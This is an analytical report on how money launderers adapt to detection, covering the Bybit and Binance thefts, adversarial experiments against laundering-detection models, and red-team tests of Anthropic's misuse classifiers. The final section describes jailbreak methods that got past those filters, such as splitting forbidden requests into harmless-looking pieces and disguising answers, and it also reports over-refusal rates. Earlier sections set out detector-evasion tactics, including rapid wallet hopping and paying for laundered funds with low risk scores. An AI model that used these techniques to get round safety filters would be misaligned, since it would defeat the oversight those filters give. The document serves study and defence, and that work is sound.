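In *Tracing Transactions Across Cryptocurrency Ledgers*, Yousaf, Kappos and Meiklejohn (2019) applied this kind of matching to 13 months of trades at ShapeShift, a swap service that published its recent trades. They also looked for links between customers who seemed unrelated. They concluded that analysts could follow complex activity across ledgers, so criminals could not rely on a swap to hide them. A launderer can make matching harder by splitting the sum, waiting or choosing a service with many customers, but each takes time or money.

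Investigators can trace money through some services without matching deposits to withdrawals. THORChain, a network of computers that lets people swap cryptocurrencies without an account, requires users to publicly state the destination address when they pay in, so using it to launder money provides very little secrecy.

Launderers still use such services heavily. Global Ledger (2026), a firm that sells tracing software, calculated that thieves sent $2.01 billion of stolen cryptocurrency through bridges in 2025, more than three times as much as through mixers. The firm suggests that the likely reasons are speed, available funds and decentralisation. The timing would also fit a response to the sanctions on mixers. But launderers could have moved to bridges without the sanctions, because mixers can hide only a limited amount at once, and a thief who wants to exchange ether for bitcoin has to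 use some kind of swap anyway.

One theft may also account for much of that total. The largest theft of 2025, from the exchange Bybit, made up 36% of the year's losses, according to Global Ledger's *Laundering Race 2025* (2026). Most of the money stolen from Bybit went through THORChain. A change in the yearly figures may therefore reflect one group's choice rather than something launderers in general had learned.

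### The Bybit theft

Bybit is based in Dubai. On February 21, 2025, hackers took about $1.46 billion in ether and related tokens from it, and the FBI blamed a North Korean group that it calls TraderTraitor. The laundering went roughly as follows:

1. The thieves exchanged the other tokens for ether. A company that issues a token can often freeze it, but nobody can freeze ether itself.
2. Within about two hours, they had divided the ether among some 50 addresses, with around 10,000 ether in each.
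3. They split it further and swapped most of it for bitcoin. On March 4, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that 83% was now in bitcoin, spread over nearly 7,000 wallets, and that 72% of the total had gone through THORChain.
4. They began sending some of the money through services that hid where it went next. Zhou said that investigators could still trace 77% but had lost sight of 20%. Companies had frozen the remaining 3%.

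Investigators later found that about 1.3 trillion won (roughly $900 million) of the stolen ether may have reached five Binance accounts after THORChain converted it to bitcoin, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Evidence Suggests Binance Involved in Laundering Over 1 Trillion Won*. The evidence is that activity in the accounts and on THORChain surged at the same time. The head of ChainArgos, a tracing firm, said the stolen ether was the only plausible source of so much money. Nobody has confirmed who owned the accounts, and matching total volumes is weaker evidence than matching individual payments.

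The first step, exchanging tokens for ether, is the best evidence of adaptation. It prevents the tokens' issuers from freezing the money, though it costs fees and does nothing to hide the funds. The thieves did it immediately, so they had probably learned to do so from earlier thefts.

Limited mixer capacity explains the thieves' use of THORChain better than an attempt to avoid tracing does, since anyone could follow the swaps. They had stolen about 500,000 ether, which would have required about 5,000 deposits in Tornado Cash's largest pool. That pool held only about 1,300 deposits in June 2025. If it was about as full in February, the thieves would have owned roughly four-fifths of the deposits, and an analyst could have assumed that most withdrawals were theirs.

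### The Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, hackers took about $6.36 billion from Binance wallets on ten blockchains, according to TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance* (2026). Binance, once a suspected destination for North Korean money, had become North Korea's largest victim. The FBI again blamed TraderTraitor.

Much of the money was in tokens that their issuers could freeze, and the issuers did so quickly. The reported amount frozen rose over the following weeks. *It's always North Korea* (White, 2026) linked to an early estimate of $2.4 billion. TRM Labs, which traces cryptocurrency for companies and police, put it at $2.7 billion, and Reuters later reported $2.85 billion. That is about 45% of the total, compared with the 3% that companies had frozen 11 days after the Bybit theft. The difference is probably due more to what the thieves stole than to better tracing.

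The thieves converted most of what they still held into ether, as they had in 2025. By early November they had used about 12,000 wallets on 11 blockchains and made about 40,000 transactions, moving to a new wallet every 25 seconds. These figures come from Elliptic, as reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026). Elliptic's co-founder thought ordinary automation under human supervision was a more likely explanation for this speed than an AI agent.

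Each hop between wallets is recorded on a public ledger, so the hops don't hide the trail. The thieves seem to use them to stay ahead of lists of known addresses. If an exchange updated its list every hour, the thieves could use 144 new wallets between updates. Elliptic warned that a wallet could pass a check and receive stolen money hours later. The hops are better evidence of planning around a detector than the choice of a swap service is, because moving money between one's own wallets costs fees and brings it no closer to cash.

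On October 31 the FBI published a list of the thieves' addresses and asked crypto companies, including the operators of the computers that run THORChain, to block them. THORChain says it doesn't censor transactions or check who its users are. By late November, more than $600 million of the stolen money had passed through it, though Elliptic said this total might count some money twice. The figure is from *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne.

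So the FBI's request did not drive the launderers away from THORChain. They had used it for the Bybit money 20 months earlier. Bloomberg's *Hackers Behind $300 Million Crypto Theft Now Laundering Loot* (2026) reports that the thieves who took about $300 million from Kelp DAO, a financial service run by software, used it in April 2026. THORChain was also cheap, since TRM Labs estimated that it earned up to $1 million in fees from the Binance money, or less than 0.2% of the amount swapped. As long as a service will accept money from a listed address, a launderer doesn't need to disguise where the money came from. A THORChain co-founder argued that criminals would go elsewhere if it closed. He has an interest in saying so, but criminals did go elsewhere after Sinbad closed.

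The launderers also sent $342 million through a coinjoin service, clearly to hide the trail. Elliptic says they will still need someone, such as a private broker, to turn the bitcoin into cash. TRM Labs expects the whole process to take months or years.

The people moving the money may not be North Korean. Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security company DTEX, told Greig that TraderTraitor hands stolen money to Chinese launderers almost immediately, for a lump sum or a percentage, and that the launderers then carry the risk of losing it. If Barnhart is right, the launderers are specialists who can use what they learn when one client's money is frozen to move the next client's. That would also explain why the first steps look the same from one theft to another.

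### AudiA6 and the market for clean scores

AudiA6 was a laundering website that ransomware gangs used to cash out. Police shut it down on June 10, 2026, and arrested two suspected administrators in Georgia. They suspect it of laundering more than €336 million between 2022 and 2025. According to Eurojust's *Cryptocurrency money laundering site shut down thanks to coordinated investigation* (2026), customers sent stolen cryptocurrency to the group's wallets and received "cleaned" money within about an hour, minus a commission of 3% to 10%.

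The group used thousands of exchange accounts opened with stolen or purchased identities. Investigators found more than 6,000 identity records connected to them. Split equally across 6,000 identities, the €336 million would have been about €56,000 each over the whole period, which is far less likely to attract attention than moving the full sum through a few accounts.

Sandmark's *Europol Dismantles Alleged Crypto Laundering Service 'AudiA6'* (2026) reports that, according to US court filings, AudiA6 advertised that the money it returned would have a low anti-money-laundering risk score. This is an unusually direct sign that launderers were designing a service around a detector. A mixer hides the source of money, but an exchange may reject the money just because it came from a mixer, so AudiA6's customers were paying for money that an exchange would accept.

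They also paid far more than a simple swap costs. A ransomware gang with €1 million paid a commission of 3% to 10%, or €30,000 to €100,000. The THORChain fees on the Binance money work out at less than €2,000 per million. The gangs were partly paying for convenience and may not have known how to do the work themselves, but launderers who only wanted the cheapest route would not have chosen AudiA6.

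The advertisement doesn't prove that the scores stayed low. But customers kept using the service for about four years and could have checked the results with a tool like Antinalysis, so it probably worked well enough. The service also left a pattern that exchanges could have looked for. The group registered some of its accounts with email addresses at domains it controlled, and Eurojust has published 19 of them so that exchanges can find the accounts. Other launderers can read the same list and see what made AudiA6's accounts identifiable.

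### Totals for 2026 and what tracing firms count

Three thefts attributed to North Korea, from Binance, Kelp DAO and the exchange Bitget, caused about $7 billion of losses in 2026. Bitget said in October that it had lost more than $387 million. According to Greig, the tracing firm Chainalysis calculated in early November that North Korea was responsible for almost 90% of the year's losses from crypto hacks. If that share includes the Binance theft, total losses were at least about $7.8 billion. Chainalysis also put North Korea's thefts since 2021 at more than $13 billion, so more than half of that total came in 2026.

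These are totals for theft, which victims usually notice and announce. Totals for laundering are much less certain, because an analyst has to recognise the money as criminal before counting it. Chainalysis estimated that criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, including $16.1 billion through Chinese-language networks, according to Bloomberg's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026). The number of active wallets it attributes to those networks rose from a handful to nearly 1,800 in a few years. The networks have probably grown, but Chainalysis has also had several years to learn which wallets are theirs, and the published figures don't separate growth from better identification.

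The same problem affects chain-hopping. Elliptic's 2025 report found that the value of crime involving several blockchains had tripled from $7 billion in 2023, according to CryptoRank's summary, and that a third of investigations now covered more than three blockchains. Better software may explain some of that increase, since an investigator with tools for only two blockchains would lose track of the money after the first hop. Elliptic, Chainalysis and TRM Labs all sell tracing tools, so they benefit when crime looks large and complicated. They also have the best data, and outside researchers can rarely check which addresses the companies have labelled or why.

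Even theft totals vary between firms. TRM Labs' *North Korea and the Industrialization of Cryptocurrency Theft* gives more than $2.7 billion for 2025, while Global Ledger gives $4.04 billion. The firms may count different incidents or include different kinds of fraud. Comparing one firm's total for one year with the other's for the next could show a rise of about 50%, or a fall of about a third, even if the amount stolen had not changed.

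An exchange can use the same uncertainty to make crime look small. In November 2025, Binance cited data from Chainalysis and TRM Labs to claim that only 0.018% to 0.023% of trading volume at the seven largest exchanges was directly linked to illicit wallets. Chainalysis replied that the analysis left out key data, according to DL News, and Binance told ICIJ it was open to including more categories. Counting only direct links greatly lowers the figure. A thief can break the direct link by moving money through one unlabelled address before depositing it, and the Binance thieves were creating a new address every 25 seconds.

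## Experiments on laundering detection models

Transaction records and blockchains show only what launderers did. To measure how many more laundering payments a detector would have missed if launderers had behaved differently, researchers train a detection model, alter the laundering in the data, and run the model again on the altered version. Most of these experiments use simulated transactions because real bank data is confidential and rarely shows which payments were criminal.

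### How a graph model scores a payment

Most of the experiments test graph neural networks, which judge a payment partly by the accounts and payments around it. The model starts with a list of numbers for each account. In each round, it updates the list using the payments that the account has received:

h′ = f((1 + ε)h + Σ m)

Here h is the account's current list, and each m combines the sender's list with the details of one payment, such as its amount and time. The model learns the weight ε and the function f, a small neural network, from examples. Some versions also pass information from receivers back to senders.

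An account that receives 20 payments in a day could belong to a small shop. After one round, its list reflects the 20 payers. After two, it also reflects whether those payers had just received similar sums, which would be odd for a shop's customers. The model then combines the sender's list, the receiver's list and the payment's own details into a score. A launderer can therefore change a payment's score by changing only other payments nearby.

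Researchers compare models using precision, the share of flagged payments that are illicit, and recall, the share of illicit payments that the model flags. Lowering the threshold score for flagging a payment raises recall but usually lowers precision. PR-AUC, the area under the precision–recall curve, summarises this trade-off over all thresholds. If the model ranks payments from most to least suspicious, PR-AUC is roughly the average of the precision measured at each illicit payment in the list.

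Suppose a model ranks ten payments by suspicion, and the two illicit ones come first and fourth. Precision is 1/1 at the first illicit payment and 2/4 at the second, so PR-AUC is about 0.75. If a launderer pushes the second one down to tenth place, precision there falls to 2/10 and PR-AUC drops by a fifth, to 0.60. A bank that reviews the top five payments would then catch one illicit payment instead of two, while a bank that reviews only the top three would still catch one.

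PR-AUC suits laundering detection because illicit payments are rare. If 1 payment in 1,000 is illicit, a model that flags nothing is 99.9% accurate, but a model that ranks payments at random has a PR-AUC of only about 0.001. ROC-AUC, a more common measure, compares recall with the share of legitimate payments flagged. A detector can have an excellent ROC-AUC even when about 11 in 12 of its alerts are wrong, as in the earlier example.

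### Rerouting money between criminal accounts

In *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis*, Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues (2026) tested how much a launderer could gain just by changing where illicit payments go. They used two sets of simulated bank transactions published by IBM. One has 5.1 million payments, about 1 in 1,000 of them illicit, and the other has 6.9 million, about 1 in 2,000 illicit.

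The attacker in the experiment may replace the receiver of an illicit payment with another criminal account. The sender, amount and time stay the same, and the attacker can't add payments or touch legitimate ones. The attack works like this:

1. Give each illicit payment a probability of being rerouted, and give each criminal account a score as its possible new receiver.
2. Use the model's gradients, which show how a small change in each of these numbers would affect the model's errors, to adjust them all so that the errors increase.
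3. Scale the probabilities back so that the expected number of reroutings stays within a set limit, and repeat up to 100 times.
4. Take the probabilities from whichever repetition increased the errors most, draw 50 random sets of reroutings from them, and keep the set that lowers PR-AUC the most.

The main model, Multi-GIN, lost up to one fifth of its PR-AUC when the attacker rerouted half of the illicit payments, and less than 5% when the attacker rerouted 5% or fewer. In the first dataset, whose test period has 1,611 illicit payments, those shares are about 805 and 80 payments. Rerouting the same number of payments at random did much less damage, so most of the loss came from the attacker's choice of which payments to move and where to send them.

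A second model, Multi-PNA, lost about 24% on one dataset and only 3% on the other, again with half of the illicit payments rerouted. The loss of one fifth is therefore specific to one model and particular data, and it would be a mistake to expect the same loss at a bank.

The attacker also has far more information than any launderer. It knows every parameter of the model, every payment in the network and which payments are illicit. Lowd and Meek's spammer needed thousands of queries to learn much less about a filter. In the first dataset, the attacker can also send money to any of 6,357 criminal accounts. A real gang would control only some of these, and probably wouldn't send its proceeds to the others.

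The attack also doesn't track whether accounts have the money they pay out. If account A was due to pay B, which would then pay C, the attacker can send A's payment to D instead, and B still pays C with money it never received. A launderer whose accounts could only send money they had would have fewer useful ways to reroute payments. However, real launderers can also change amounts, wait, or open new accounts, which the experiment didn't allow.

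Heijmans and colleagues then tried adversarial training, in which they attacked the current version of the model in each round and trained it on the altered network. After training with 20% of illicit payments rerouted, the model lost only about as much performance as the original model had lost to random rerouting, even when the attacker rerouted half of the illicit payments. On unaltered data, adversarial training changed PR-AUC by at most 1.3 percentage points, and the models trained at 20% improved slightly. Training with 10% rerouted gave less protection, and on the first dataset that model kept getting worse as the attack grew beyond 10%.

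That is a good improvement with very little downside, but the researchers tested the defence with the same kind of attack they had used in training. They acknowledge that a model trained only against rerouting may still be vulnerable to changes in amounts or timing.

The defence also reduced detection on unaltered data more when the attacker had more freedom. In another test, Heijmans and colleagues let the attacker reroute any payment, legitimate or not, to any account. Rerouting 10% of all payments cut PR-AUC by 39% to 70%, depending on the dataset. Adversarial training helped, but lowered PR-AUC on unaltered data by 2.0 to 6.5 points. On two of the four datasets, the adversarially trained model did worse than the original against attacks on up to 2% of payments. No launderer could carry out the full attack, which on the smallest dataset would mean rerouting about 86,000 payments, more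 than 50 times the number of illicit ones. But a bank doesn't know exactly what its launderers can do, and training against unrealistically strong attacks may reduce detection more than the attacks themselves would.

The researchers also considered whether a bank could detect the rerouting itself. In a simpler artificial network, they required the attacker to keep the number of two- and three-account loops almost unchanged. This reduced the drop in the model's PR-AUC by less than one point, so a monitor that counted those loops would have been nearly useless. They did not repeat this test on the bank data.

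### Changing the pattern without seeing the detector

A launderer who knows nothing about the model can still alter a scheme in the hope of evading it. Clark (2025) tested this on the first of the two IBM datasets in *The Impact of Realistic Laundering Subgraph Perturbations*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology. Clark changed the laundering by adding intermediary accounts, merging accounts, and splitting accounts into several. A program chose at random where to make the changes, with no feedback from the detector.

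Clark reported results as F1 scores, calculated as 2PR ÷ (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall at a single threshold. The table shows results for one of the two models. The second column gives the number of laundering payments, scaled so that the original total is 1,000.

| Change | Laundering payments | Share caught | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 71% | 0.73 |
| Add intermediaries to 80% of payments | 1,800 | 45% | 0.58 |
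| Merge accounts (80% setting) | 485 | 47% | 0.49 |
| Split accounts (80% setting) | 2,815 | 71% | 0.79 |
| Add intermediaries to 60%, then split some of the accounts involved | 2,592 | 43% | 0.57 |

Splitting accounts raised the detector's F1 score. Clark suggests that this is because the copied accounts gave the model more surrounding activity to learn from, but a simpler explanation is that there were now nearly three times as many laundering payments to find. The model caught the same share of them as before, and its precision and recall imply that false positives stayed at roughly 230 on the scale of the table, so a larger share of its alerts was correct. Merging had the opposite effect. It lowered F1 more than any other change, although the model caught about the same share of laundering payments as when Clark added intermediaries.

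The drop from 71% to 45% also overstates what a launderer gains from intermediaries, because each one turns a single payment into two. If the model's decisions on the two payments were independent, it would flag at least one of them about 70% of the time, almost as often as it flagged the original. Decisions on linked payments probably aren't independent, so the real figure is likely lower. But if a bank investigates the whole chain after one alert, its detection rate falls much less than the per-payment rate in the table.

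Intermediaries cost money too. In Clark's design, adding an intermediary to 80% of 1,000 payments takes 800 new accounts. Oscar Nunez-Flores charged bribes of $500 to $2,500 per account at TD Bank. At that rate, 800 accounts would cost $400,000 to $2 million. A launderer could save money by reusing accounts, but that would create links between payments that a graph model might detect.

The combined change lowered F1 by about 23% for this model and 19% for the other. These losses are close to the largest PR-AUC losses in the rerouting study when the attacker could move only illicit payments, although that attacker knew everything about the detector. The comparison is rough because the measures and models differ, but a launderer with plenty of accounts may not need to know much about the detector. This also makes it harder to treat evasion as evidence of learning, since someone who adds layers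 out of habit would benefit as much as someone who had worked out which patterns the model detects.

### Practising on a copy of the detector

Criminals can also build their own detection model and test their plans on it first. In *AdvBench*, a master's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, Biarese (2023) simulated this for bank fraud. A thief with access to a customer's account tries to send the money out without the bank blocking the payment, and can choose only the amount and the time. Fraud is a different crime from laundering, but people who structure deposits adjust the same two things.

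The data consisted of 471,787 payments from an Italian bank in 2014 and 2015. About 0.12% were frauds, so Biarese added artificial ones to bring the share to 1%. In the scenario with the least knowledge, the thief knew nothing about the bank's detector but had older payment data from the same bank and up to 45 days of each victim's history. The thief used these to train a substitute model and sent only the frauds it classified as legitimate. In the scenario with full knowledge, the thief tested frauds on an exact copy of the bank's detector.

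Biarese compared two families of algorithms for designing the frauds. Decision-based algorithms use only a model's output, while gradient-based ones also use its internal calculations. The table shows how many millions of euros were stolen over eight simulated weeks with one algorithm from each family, using the most cautious of three strategies. The gradient-based algorithms can't work directly on the first two types of detector, which are built from decision trees.

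| Bank's detector | Decision-based, substitute | Decision-based, exact copy | Gradient-based, substitute | Gradient-based, exact copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 2.70 | 3.60 | 1.38 | not possible |
| XGBoost | 2.14 | 4.98 | 0.84 | not possible |
| Neural network | 0.13 | 2.65 | 0.10 | 1.16 |
| Logistic regression | 0.56 | 3.29 | 0.10 | 2.59 |
| Support vector machine | 0.92 | 1.02 | 0.26 | 1.35 |

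With a substitute, the thief generally stole far more using decision-based algorithms than gradient-based ones. This doesn't show that a detector's yes-or-no answers are more useful to an attacker than its inner workings, because the answers came from the substitute, not the bank's detector, and the two families of algorithms used different substitutes. The gradient-based algorithms needed a neural network, which wrongly flagged legitimate payments more than 13 times as often as the XGBoost substitute did. It therefore held back many frauds that the bank would have let through.

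Under the cautious strategy, 98% to 100% of the frauds that the neural network did pass succeeded against the bank's XGBoost detector, compared with 84% to 92% for the decision-based algorithms. Biarese attributes the difference in money stolen to the substitute, and the results with an exact copy support this. With an exact copy, for example, attacks using each of the nine algorithms stole between €1.9 million and €3.3 million against logistic regression.

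The value of keeping a model secret varied even more. Compared with a substitute trained on the bank's old data, an exact copy of the neural network raised the decision-based algorithm's takings about twentyfold, but an exact copy of the random forest raised them by only a third. A bank using the random forest would have gained little by hiding it from a thief who had that data. But few criminals have such data, and Biarese warns that using the same bank for the substitute and the real model may have affected the results. A substitute trained on another bank's customers would probably have been worse.

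The simulated bank retrained its detector every two weeks, labeling each fraud it had missed as a legitimate payment. This labeling is pessimistic for fraud, because victims complain, but more realistic for laundering, where the account holder is often part of the scheme and nobody reports a loss. A laundering detector that retrains on its own decisions could gradually learn to treat a successful launderer as a normal customer.

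### When a dark market closed

A detector can also fail without anyone attacking it. In *Anti-Money Laundering in Bitcoin*, Weber, Weidele and colleagues (2019) worked with the tracing firm Elliptic to publish data on 203,769 real bitcoin transactions, in 49 snapshots taken about two weeks apart. Elliptic had labelled 4,545 as illicit and 42,019 as legitimate, based on who sent them, and left the rest unlabelled.

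The researchers trained several models on the first 34 snapshots and tested them on the last 15. The best of the main models was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. It caught 67% of illicit transactions with 96% precision, for an F1 of 0.788, compared with 0.628 for a basic graph neural network.

Those averages don't show that every model did badly after a dark market (an online market for drugs and other illegal goods) closed around the 43rd snapshot. Weber and colleagues retrained the random forest after each snapshot, using the correct labels, but it still failed. Real investigators would have had to wait much longer for those labels.

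Newer models had the same problem. *EasyDGL* (2023) reports that a model called SpikeNet had an F1 score of 0.520 for illicit transactions in snapshots 40 to 42, but only 0.005 in snapshots 43 to 46. Its overall accuracy rose from 83% to 86% because there were fewer illicit transactions to miss, so an operator who watched only accuracy would have thought the model was improving.

In *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability*, Maganti (2026) attributes the collapse mainly to a fall in the share of labelled transactions that were illicit, from 11.6% to 0.3%. One snapshot had only three illicit transactions among 960. A fall that large would lower any detector's score, even if the detector worked as well as before. For example, a model that catches 67% of illicit transactions and wrongly flags 0.4% of legitimate ones has an F1 of 0.79 when 11.6% of transactions are illicit, but 0.45 when only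 0.3% are.

But SpikeNet's score fell almost to zero, so it must also have been catching a much smaller share of the illicit transactions. A model with a fixed boundary would have caught about the same share as before if those transactions had still looked the same. Maganti found that transactions as a whole had changed little, but 99.7% of the labelled ones were legitimate by then, so this comparison could easily miss a change in the illicit ones. Most likely, the models had mainly learned to recognise the closed market's transactions and could not recognise the others.

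The dataset doesn't show where the market's customers went. *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (2019), a study of bitcoin payments to such markets, found that closures reduce trading only temporarily, which suggests that buyers and sellers usually move to another market. Some of the apparent fall in crime may therefore have been trade moving to addresses that Elliptic had not yet labelled. The result for a bank or exchange is similar whether launderers are avoiding its detector or have lost their usual market, but only avoidance would be evidence of learning.

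Maganti also questions whether graph networks help on this data. In a stricter test that kept all later transactions out of training, a random forest scored 0.821 and the best graph network 0.689. Weber and colleagues had already found in 2019 that a random forest beat their graph networks, with a score of 0.788. Maganti gives that score as 0.64 and presents the new result as overturning a consensus.

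### How simulators represent adaptation

IBM released datasets from its simulator but not the simulator itself, which also limits research on how launderers adapt. The two Delft studies could only edit transactions that had already been generated. They could not rerun the simulation with launderers who behaved differently from the start.

*AMLGENTEX* (Östman, Callisen and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulator that anyone can run, built with the Swedish banks Handelsbanken and Swedbank. In one experiment, it generated 16 weeks of payments among 100,000 accounts, 1,850 of them involved in laundering. The launderers used three patterns for the first eight weeks and then switched to new ones. The researchers trained models on the first eight weeks and tested them on eight-week periods that began progressively later.

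Performance fell at first, recovered when new patterns made up about half of the test period, and then fell again. The new patterns began much like some of the old ones, with many accounts paying one or one account paying many. The models could detect those first steps but not the later ones. A bank that checked its detector soon after such a switch might therefore think it was working well when it was about to fail.

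The researchers scheduled the launderers' switch, so it did not depend on whether the detector caught anyone. Östman and colleagues say that their simulator has no feedback loop in which criminals learn from detection. The experiment can therefore show how much a change of pattern worsens a model's performance, but not how soon launderers would change their pattern or whether they would choose one that evades detection.

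The researchers also chose how difficult the task was, by tuning the simulated laundering until a simple detector's false-positive rate was close to 98%, the top of the range reported for real systems. Comparing models on such data can be informative, but their scores are weak evidence of how much laundering a real bank would catch.

*Simulating and Classifying Behavior in Adversarial Environments Based on Action-State Traces* (Borrajo, Veloso and Shah, 2020) describes an earlier J.P. Morgan simulator that gave criminals more independence. Its simulated customers and criminals plan actions to reach their goals, which can produce laundering that no investigator has seen before. The researchers trained their classifier on only ten simulated examples of each kind of behaviour and tested it on 20 more. New behaviour is useful for testing a detector, but it doesn't show how launderers would adapt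 to one. The simulated launderer in Ni and colleagues' work does respond to frozen accounts, though its costs of adapting were also assumptions.

In none of these experiments did a person try to learn how to evade a working bank detector from what a customer can see. A bank could run this test with its own money and staff, and count how many payments the staff make before they find a way to evade the detector. AI companies already run tests of this kind on their misuse filters.

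## Red-team tests of AI misuse filters

In a red-team test, a company or government asks people to attack a system to find its weaknesses before someone dangerous does. Testers of a misuse filter usually get a list of questions that the model should refuse, and look for a jailbreak that makes the model answer them. The result is often a number of hours, either the total all testers spent or the time until one succeeded. Both numbers depend on who the testers are, what they earn, what they can see after each attempt and how many questions they have to get answered. Anthropic has published these conditions for two generations of its filters.

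### Anthropic's first classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of misuse classifiers, one for requests and one for answers. To train them, Anthropic's researchers wrote a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the model may and may not discuss, and had a language model produce examples of both. The model may discuss high-school chemistry, for instance, but not how to buy restricted chemicals. The researchers then translated and reworded the examples, or disguised them with known jailbreak techniques. A bank often has to wait for investigators to confirm a new kind of laundering before it can train a model to detect it, whereas Anthropic can add a line to the list and generate new examples.

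The researchers tested a prototype on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They invited 405 people through HackerOne, a platform that pays outsiders to find security flaws, and gave them ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A tester could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many of the questions a jailbreak got the model to answer. Over two months, 183 people actively took part, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked at least three times.

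A language model graded each answer by counting how many expected details it contained. An answer passed if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. No tester's jailbreak passed on all ten questions. Under a stricter standard, which required about as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no tester got more than six questions answered.

Sharma and colleagues estimated the testers' effort from usage logs, which they calibrated with the testers' own reports. Their central estimate was 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417), so the "over 3,000 hours" in the paper's summary is cautious.

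One tester did seem to have found a universal jailbreak, but a programming error had let testers read up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) after the classifier flagged an answer. The researchers did not count it because the classifier itself had worked, although an attacker would get the same text whether the fault was in the classifier or elsewhere in the system.

The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so the researchers built a more lenient version. Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the results of 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. The increase in refusals, measured on 5,000 conversations, amounts to about 19 extra refusals and was not statistically significant.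 The 4.4% figure covers only a prepared set of attacks that nobody adjusted after seeing which ones failed.

### The public challenge

In February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a guarded model for a week. Participants had to get past eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, 13,960 people spent more than 10,000 hours trying. Only 339 got past even one question, and they spent about 3,700 hours.

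Nobody answered all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did so in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak. A second participant's jailbreak was borderline, because they had to supply parts of one answer and rework the attack for some of the other questions. The other two used methods that did not count as universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. It had announced the first prizes only on the third day, so lower effort may partly explain why nobody succeeded in the first five days.

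Two conditions made the challenge easier than a real attack. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in ordinary use it could have investigated people who kept getting blocked and updated the classifiers. The participants therefore closely resembled the adversary in Lowd and Meek's theory. Even so, only about 1 in 3,500 of those who tried got all eight answers.

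### Reading the question and the answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a weakness that further testing exposed in using separate classifiers for inputs and outputs. Some attackers broke a forbidden request into pieces that looked harmless to the input classifier. Others got the model to answer in disguised terms, which looked harmless to an output classifier that could not see the question.

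These disguises made the model less capable. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2%, but it scored only 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. An attacker who gets past the filter may therefore get worse help than an honest user. The researchers were concerned by the gap between the two attacks because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that weaken the model less.

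The researchers replaced the input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks the question together with the answer as the model writes it. Testers found fewer serious weaknesses per attempt, but the new classifier cost 50% more to run than the old pair. The researchers then put a cheaper classifier in front of it, so the exchange classifier had to check only about 10% of traffic.

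The final version uses an even cheaper first stage. As a model writes, it computes thousands of numbers for each token, and a linear probe uses those numbers to estimate whether the exchange is harmful:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of numbers, w is a list of weights learned from examples, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Because the model has already computed a, the probe adds almost no computation. For a 27-billion-parameter model, Cunningham and colleagues calculated that a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. During training they averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not make a whole answer look harmful.

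The probe checks everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a separate classifier. The system then combines the two raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the probe gives a score of 2 and the classifier gives −3, where positive scores mean harmful. The final score is (0.55 × 2) + (0.45 × −3) = −0.25, so with a threshold of zero the filter allows the answer. The probe and the classifier make rather different mistakes, and in tests on about 7,000 recorded exchanges, the combination blocked more attacks than either did alone.

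In December 2025, Anthropic ran this system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Out of every million exchanges, the probe sent about 55,000 to the second stage, which cleared about 99% of them, like a bank analyst who dismisses most alerts. The system flagged about 500 for refusal.

Those 500 flags are the 0.05% refusal rate reported in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The paper describes this as an 87% drop from the first generation's 0.38%, and puts the added computing at about 1%. The saving in computing is large, but the drop in refusals is probably much smaller than 87%. Cunningham and colleagues report a rate of only 0.073% for their own rebuilt version of the earlier system, and refusals fell by about a third from that rate.

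The 0.05% refusal rate includes requests the system was right to refuse, so the false-positive rate is lower. But the 0.05% is an average over all users, most of whom never ask about biology or chemistry. On harmless scientific requests, the probe alone raised more flags than the separate classifiers did. The system could therefore refuse a virology student far more often than once in 2,000 exchanges.

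### What "no universal jailbreak" meant

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts to get the final system to answer eight questions. They could earn up to $35,000. Cunningham and colleagues report that nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single attack that gets the system to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

One attack did get answers to six or seven of the questions at that level, and it took 30 hours to find. The researchers classed it as a "high-risk vulnerability", their term for any attack that gets answers to more than five. The same paper defines a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of questions, and this attack may well have met that definition. One or two missing answers would not necessarily stop someone planning to make a weapon.

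The table compares the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested. Computing cost is relative to the first-generation system.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | Attacks that answered all eight | Computing cost | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 1 | 150% | 0.038% |
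| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

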